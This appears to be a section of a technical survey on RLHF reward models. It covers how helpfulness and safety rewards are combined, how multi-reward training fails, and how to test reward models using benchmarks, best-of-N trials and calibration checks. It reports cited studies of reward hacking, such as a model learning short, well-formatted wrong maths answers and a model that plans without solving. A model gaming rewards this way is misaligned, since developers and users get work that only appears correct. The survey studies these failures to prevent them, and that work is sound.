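One weakness of the payment data is that annotators only stated what they would pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that stated and actual payments are not very different, but those studies concerned other goods. Annotators also agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples. Finally, the method assumes that an annotator's payment reflects the developer's priorities, but a healthy annotator may offer little for a correct answer about a rare disease.

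Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" are easier to collect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models them as ordered categories, and its reward models predict the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. The grades distinguish a small improvement from a large one on the same prompt. They help less across prompts, since an annotator may use "much better" for both a livelier poem and a safe dose of medicine. Language models could cheaply put dollar values on improvements, but *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) warns that a model whose choices follow a consistent order may still give incoherent dollar amounts.

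### Combining helpfulness and safety

A developer with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety faces the same problem within a single prompt. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 1 for each. The first has the higher sum, 3 against 2. Replacing the helpfulness scores with their square roots keeps their order, but the sums become 1.73 and 2, so the second response is now chosen. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the responses when there is one score, but also on the gaps between scores when the developer adds two.

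Training both reward models with BT doesn't put their scores in a common unit, because the gaps between BT scores shrink as annotators disagree more. If annotators disagreed twice as widely about safety, safety would get half the weight in the sum.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also use their log-sigmoid re-scoring, described earlier, to combine rewards for different qualities. They choose a reference response for each quality, which for safety can be a stock refusal, and add up the re-scored rewards. Each re-scored reward is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the response to that quality's reference. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability that people would prefer the response to both references. This assumes that the judgements of the two qualities are independent for a given response.

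Suppose one response beats each reference 90% of the time. Another beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the safety reference 99% of the time. Each response's raw BT scores sum to 4.4, because the second response's high safety score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The first response has an 81% probability of beating both references, compared with 45% for the second, so with a KL weight of 1, the log-sigmoid sum favours the first response by a factor of 1.8.

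Wang, Nagpal and colleagues counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-sigmoid sum produced more successes than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in best-of-N and in reinforcement learning. It did so even for policies close to the starting point, where reward hacking is rare, so the improvement probably comes from how the scores are combined. But this measure of success matches the goal built into the method. A developer who would accept a small loss in harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness might prefer another rule.

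OpenAI multiplies the scores directly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward they used in training GPT-5 on safety-related prompts:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A response that severely violates safety rules has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal that offers useful alternatives can still get a good reward.

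Multiplying scores requires a meaningful zero, because even an affine transformation can change which response has the higher product. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. The products are 0.27 and 0.32. Adding 0.2 to both safety scores changes the products to 0.45 and 0.40, which reverses the order. BT scores have no fixed zero, so a developer can't multiply them without first choosing a reference to set it.

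OpenAI found that, compared with training models to refuse or comply, the new training made them safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, and more helpful overall. The new training also changed the examples that the models imitated first, so the result doesn't show that multiplying rewards works better than adding them.

A third approach sets a limit on harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF, a method that trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. The developer doesn't have to choose a fixed exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, but the size of the costs still matters. Suppose a policy gives a harmless answer with a cost of −1 nine times in ten, and a harmful answer with a cost of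 5 the rest of the time. The average cost is −0.4, which meets a limit of 0. If the cost model had given the harmful answer a cost of 20, the two answers would be ranked the same way, but the average would be 1.1, which exceeds the limit.

The 2025 method also guarantees with high confidence that the policy meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does not change the language model's weights, and instead balances reward against cost as the model generates text. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) treats safety as the primary goal and helpfulness as secondary, and normalises their advantages separately before combining them.

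### When the easier goal wins

Training on a sum of rewards can make a model worse at one of its goals even when every reward is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Within five training steps, the model learned to write short, neatly formatted, wrong answers, and the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

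Their remedy raises the weights of rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 60.7%, compared with 37.5% for fixed equal weights and 55.9% before training. Fixed weights did better on the average of accuracy, format and length, at 75.4 against 66.8. However, an equally weighted sum was the wrong goal, because a wrong answer in the right format has almost no value.

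*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) found that giving the harder goal a larger weight may not stop the policy from concentrating on the easier one. Making one reward conditional on the other worked better. For instance, a response earns the reward for brevity only if its answer is correct. The developer can then put correctness first without deciding how much brevity would make up for a wrong answer.

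GRPO loses information when it normalises the sum of several rewards. Suppose a group contains two responses, and one fails both of two tests. The other gets the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so passing both tests gives twice the advantage of passing one. It led to better results than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. But separate normalisation also gives every reward the same spread within a group, so a developer who wants some rewards to matter more than others has to use weights or conditions.

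### Rewards summed over steps

As with sums over goals, a learned reward can rank the individual steps of a task correctly and still rank their sums incorrectly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues use the example of a robot that earns a reward for each room it cleans. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, and the learned rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2. The order of the rooms is correct. But if the robot has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, cleaning the kitchen earns more true reward (3 against 2.5), while cleaning the other two earns more learned reward (2.5 against 2).

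The same problem can affect language models that receive a score for each step of their reasoning. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that training on the sum of these scores collapsed almost immediately. In one of their examples, the model's planning steps scored well, but its solution steps contained errors. Training on the sum encouraged planning and discouraged attempts at a solution, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem.

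Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest step score, which researchers already used to pick the best of several solutions. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has three scores of 0.6. The first has the higher sum (1.9 against 1.8) although one of its steps is probably wrong, but the second has the higher minimum (0.6 against 0.1). Training on the minimum reached the same performance as training on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also used checked answers for a tenth of the problems, and averaged 53.3% accuracy on five benchmarks.

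Taking the minimum also removes some of the dependence on gaps. Applying the same monotone transformation to every step score doesn't change which solution has the best weakest step, so best-of-N returns the same solution. Reinforcement learning still depends on the gaps because it averages the minimum over many solutions and prompts.

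## Testing a reward model before relying on it

The usual first test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it ranks as the labels do. This is easy to measure and doesn't require the true reward. But it tests only the order of the scores, and it is less reliable even for that when many labels are wrong.

### The ceiling on pairwise accuracy

If annotators are right 75% of the time, a reward model with a perfect ranking scores 75%. Label noise also narrows the differences between imperfect models. Suppose a model has the true order on a share a of pairs, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. Its measured accuracy is then

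0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a

If a random 25% of the test labels are wrong, a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly scores 70%, and one that ranks 80% correctly scores 65%, so a real difference of ten points shows up as five. With 1,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 49 kinds of request, puts typical agreement between annotators at 70–80%. As with the summary judges earlier, the ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy is higher than the rate of agreement, at about 85% when annotators agree 75% of the time. A developer can raise the ceiling by collecting more labels per pair. If three independent annotators are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time.

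A score above the estimated ceiling is a bad sign, because the model may have learned the annotators' biases. If annotators reliably favour longer answers, for example, a model that learns this habit can match their labels more often than the true ranking would. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues more generally that human approval is used for both training and evaluation, so the two tend to fail together. Collecting more test labels from the same annotators won't reveal the problem.

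### Studies of whether accuracy predicts results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, optimised a policy against the proxy's scores, and divided the resulting gain in true reward by the gain from optimising the true reward directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

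In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to label pairs of responses, trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO, and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on earlier Arena votes correlated at 0.77 with its policy's rating, higher than any other measure of agreement with people that they tried. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they counted mainly the categories in which each reward model did worst. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. With only nine reward models, though, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95.

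Zhou and colleagues compared reward models' scores on the RMB benchmark with the quality of the responses the models picked, from sets of five, on other benchmarks. They found positive rank correlations between the two. Test items that required the model to rank one good response above several worse ones predicted quality better than items with a single pair of responses. Zhou and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

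Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both uses in *RewardBench 2*. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results on seven other benchmarks, where the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. The researchers also trained a policy with PPO on each of 17 reward models. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu, averaged 54.1 points on nine tasks before this training.

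| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

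The reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and the best picks, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Newer studies report weaker correlations. *R-Align* (2026) found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of generative judges and the results of reinforcement learning. On one benchmark, a score that also checked the judges' reasons had a correlation of 0.95. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N and 0.37 with PPO. Two rival benchmarks had lower correlations. The published values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, so chance could easily account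 for the differences.

### Why the studies disagree

The correlation between benchmark score and final performance depends on which reward models researchers compare. The individual results of all 17 PPO runs in the table give a correlation of 0.72, but without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72. A benchmark can therefore identify a broken reward model but may not help researchers choose between good ones. The judges in *R-Align* all had accuracies between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, a range too narrow for accuracy to explain much of the variation in final performance.

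How the optimiser uses the scores also matters. Frick and colleagues built each DPO pair from the highest-scoring of 16 responses and another at a randomly chosen rank, so their experiment tested only the order of the scores. Best-of-N also uses only the order, but PPO responds to the gaps between scores as well.

Tests also predict results better when they resemble the final use. Frick and colleagues took both their test labels and their final ratings from Chatbot Arena voters. When Wen and colleagues paraphrased the test prompts, accuracy became a steadily worse predictor of PPO results, though its prediction of best-of-N results was less affected.

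Even with a well-matched test, accuracy determines the result only under strong assumptions. Wen and colleagues analyse the case in which the learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian. Under these assumptions, a model with a share a of pairs in the true order achieves

sin(180° · (a − 0.5))

of the gain that a perfect reward model would achieve with best-of-N. This is 45% of the gain for a = 65%, 71% for a = 75% and 89% for a = 85%. In their experiments, some reward models departed from the expected pattern. With one choice of true reward, the quality of the picks hardly fell as N grew; with another, it fell for nearly every learned model, even at similar accuracy.

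### A small average error can permit a large loss

A reward model can be almost right on average and still allow a bad outcome, because optimisation changes which responses matter. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves this for a single prompt and bounded rewards. It measures the model's error ε as the root-mean-square difference between learned and true rewards on the starting policy's responses. It also defines the coverage C of a better policy as

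C = average of π(y) / π₀(y)

over the responses y that the better policy π writes, where π₀ is the starting policy. C is large if the better policy relies on responses that the starting policy rarely gives. For any optimisation method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a true reward and a reward model with error ε for which the method falls short of some policy with coverage at most C by at least

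¼ · √C · ε

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the better policy always gives a response that the starting policy writes once in 400 times, so C is 400. If the learned reward is wrong by 0.8 on that response and correct on all others, ε is only 0.04. Under the theorem, any method, however cautious, can lose at least 0.2 at this level of error. Most test pairs drawn from the starting policy would not include the response.

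This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often it occurs. However, for any policy with coverage C, the average learned reward differs from the average true reward by at most √C · ε. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so its coverage is at most N. With N = 16, the averages can differ by at most 4ε. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so a test on the starting policy's responses becomes less informative as training continues.

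### Tests for best-of-N

The developer should first look for errors among the top-ranked responses, since a reward model can rank 98% of pairs correctly and still put the worst response first. For each of a few hundred typical prompts, the developer can sample as many responses as the finished system will use. People then compare two of these, the top-scoring response and the one at the 80th percentile, with a response from the middle of the ranking. If the top response does no better than the one at the 80th percentile, its extra score is probably an error. The developer can then sample fewer responses or choose at random from the top-scoring fraction, and can add the misranked responses to the training data.

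Testing several responses per prompt usually helps. Wen and colleagues found that, for the same total number of responses, using more responses per prompt predicted results better than using more prompts. The advantage shrank as the test set grew. With a fixed number of noisy comparisons, using more responses per prompt helped for best-of-N but not noticeably for PPO.

The next step is a small trial of the whole procedure with new human labels. For each of 400 prompts, the reward model picks the best of N responses, with N set to 4, 16 and 64. Annotators compare each pick with a new ordinary response without knowing which is which. With a perfect ranking and many possible responses, the picks would actually be better 80%, 94% and 98% of the time. Annotators who are right 85% of the time would prefer the picks 71%, 81% and 84% of the time, with standard errors of about 2 percentage points.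 If the win rate falls between N = 16 and N = 64, the reward model is increasingly picking responses it overrates, and N should stay near the value with the highest win rate.

If a program can check answers, the developer can run a larger trial without annotators. Frick and colleagues did this with 32 responses per prompt. They left out most prompts for which nearly all the responses were right or nearly all were wrong. On a programming benchmark, many reward models picked worse responses when they had more to choose from.

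Both trials can miss rare but serious failures. If none of the 400 picks is dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. People may also rate a persuasive wrong answer highly for the same reason that the reward model scores it highly, so experts with time to check the facts should provide some of the labels.

### Tests for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the developer should measure accuracy on the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's prompts or responses differ much from these prompts and responses. If accuracy is far lower on the policy's responses than on the benchmark, the developer should collect training pairs from the policy and, judging by the PPO results above, build the reward model on the same language model as the policy.

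Wen and colleagues found that taking test responses from the policy did not consistently improve predictions. But all their reward models came from one language model and differed mainly in how many labels were flipped, so the experiment could not show whether such a test detects differences between reward models that come from different language models.

Shang and colleagues show that a wrong score for one of the policy's responses usually does little harm if it stays below the policy's average, because training then won't make that response more likely. The exception is when the response is actually the best one. An error also matters little if the policy almost never writes the response. They developed versions of accuracy that account for how harmful each error is. These usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes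 still weak. Their guarantee for rare responses weakens exponentially with training time, which is another reason to repeat the test as the policy changes.

The spread of scores needs a separate check, because low reward variance can slow training even when the ranking is perfect. A developer can check this by scoring 16 responses to each training prompt and looking for prompts on which the scores are nearly equal. If people see differences between those responses, the developer can train the reward model on pairs of responses from the policy or normalise the scores. Otherwise, it is better to leave those prompts out, because normalising would only amplify noise.

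A wide spread of scores can also be a fault when the answers are equally good. Malik and colleagues wrote 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". They check whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that fails the second check may teach the policy to always give the same answer, such as "red". Training on pairs that people marked as ties should help.

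To check the size of the score gaps, the developer can group pairs by the BT prediction, have ten people judge each pair, and compare the predicted probabilities with how often people choose the favoured response. Suppose people choose it 70% of the time where the model predicts 90%, and 58% of the time where it predicts 70%. Both score gaps are too large by a factor of 2.6, so dividing all the scores by 2.6 corrects them. If the 70% predictions are accurate and only the 90% predictions are too high, no single factor will work. The developer then needs to collect more informative labels or adjust the scores with a curve.

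Collecting several labels for each pair also makes it possible to find errors that don't show up in a group average. For example, a model might give its favoured response a 70% chance of being chosen in each of ten pairs. If people unanimously choose that response in seven pairs and the other response in three, the model's average prediction is right but every individual prediction is wrong.

Wen and colleagues found that expected calibration error, the usual summary of such mismatches, hardly predicted results, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. This is not surprising, since doubling every score can change the calibration error a lot without changing any best-of-N choice. The pattern of errors across groups is more useful than the summary because it shows whether the ratios between gaps are right.

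None of these checks can replace a short training run. The reward models built on Llama Instruct did well on the benchmark and with best-of-16, and their weakness appeared only during PPO. During this run, the developer can save the policy at several levels of KL divergence and ask people to compare its responses with those of the starting policy. If the learned reward keeps rising while the human win rate stalls or falls, the developer should stop earlier or strengthen the KL penalty, then retrain the reward model on the new policy's responses.

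### Tests for trade-offs

A reward model can pass every test above and still give the wrong weight to different prompts, because those tests only compare responses to the same prompt. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that also compares scores across prompts. It uses pairs of similar prompts, such as one asking what RAM stands for and another asking the same about ROM. A reward model should score the RAM answer above the ROM answer for the RAM prompt. It should also score the RAM answer higher with the RAM prompt than with the ROM prompt.

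Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model passed these two parts about 54% and 49% of the time, compared with about 82% for people. Failure on the first part is a clear fault, because both answers are to the same prompt. The second part compares scores for different prompts, and BT training on same-prompt pairs does not determine the offset between prompts. Shen and colleagues also trained one reward model on examples of this kind and found that it led to a policy that gave more useful answers.

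Matching answers to prompts doesn't show how much each prompt matters. To test whether the reward gaps reflect this, a developer can adapt Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt comparison. Someone who knows the developer's priorities chooses which of two versions of the policy they would rather release, and the developer checks whether the summed rewards favour the same one. If the sums agree with these choices no more often than a count of the prompts each version wins, the gaps contain no useful information about importance. The developer can then set weights by hand or train on stated payments instead. The test should include many rare, high-stakes prompts, since a random sample may contain none.

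When the scores cover several goals, each goal needs its own test. Zhou and colleagues ranked the top ten reward models on RMB separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.57. A reward model with a good average can therefore still be seriously weak on one goal. If it is weak on safety, for example, the developer can collect more safety comparisons or train a separate model for safety. Changing how much each goal counts in the total score won't correct a wrong ranking within one goal.
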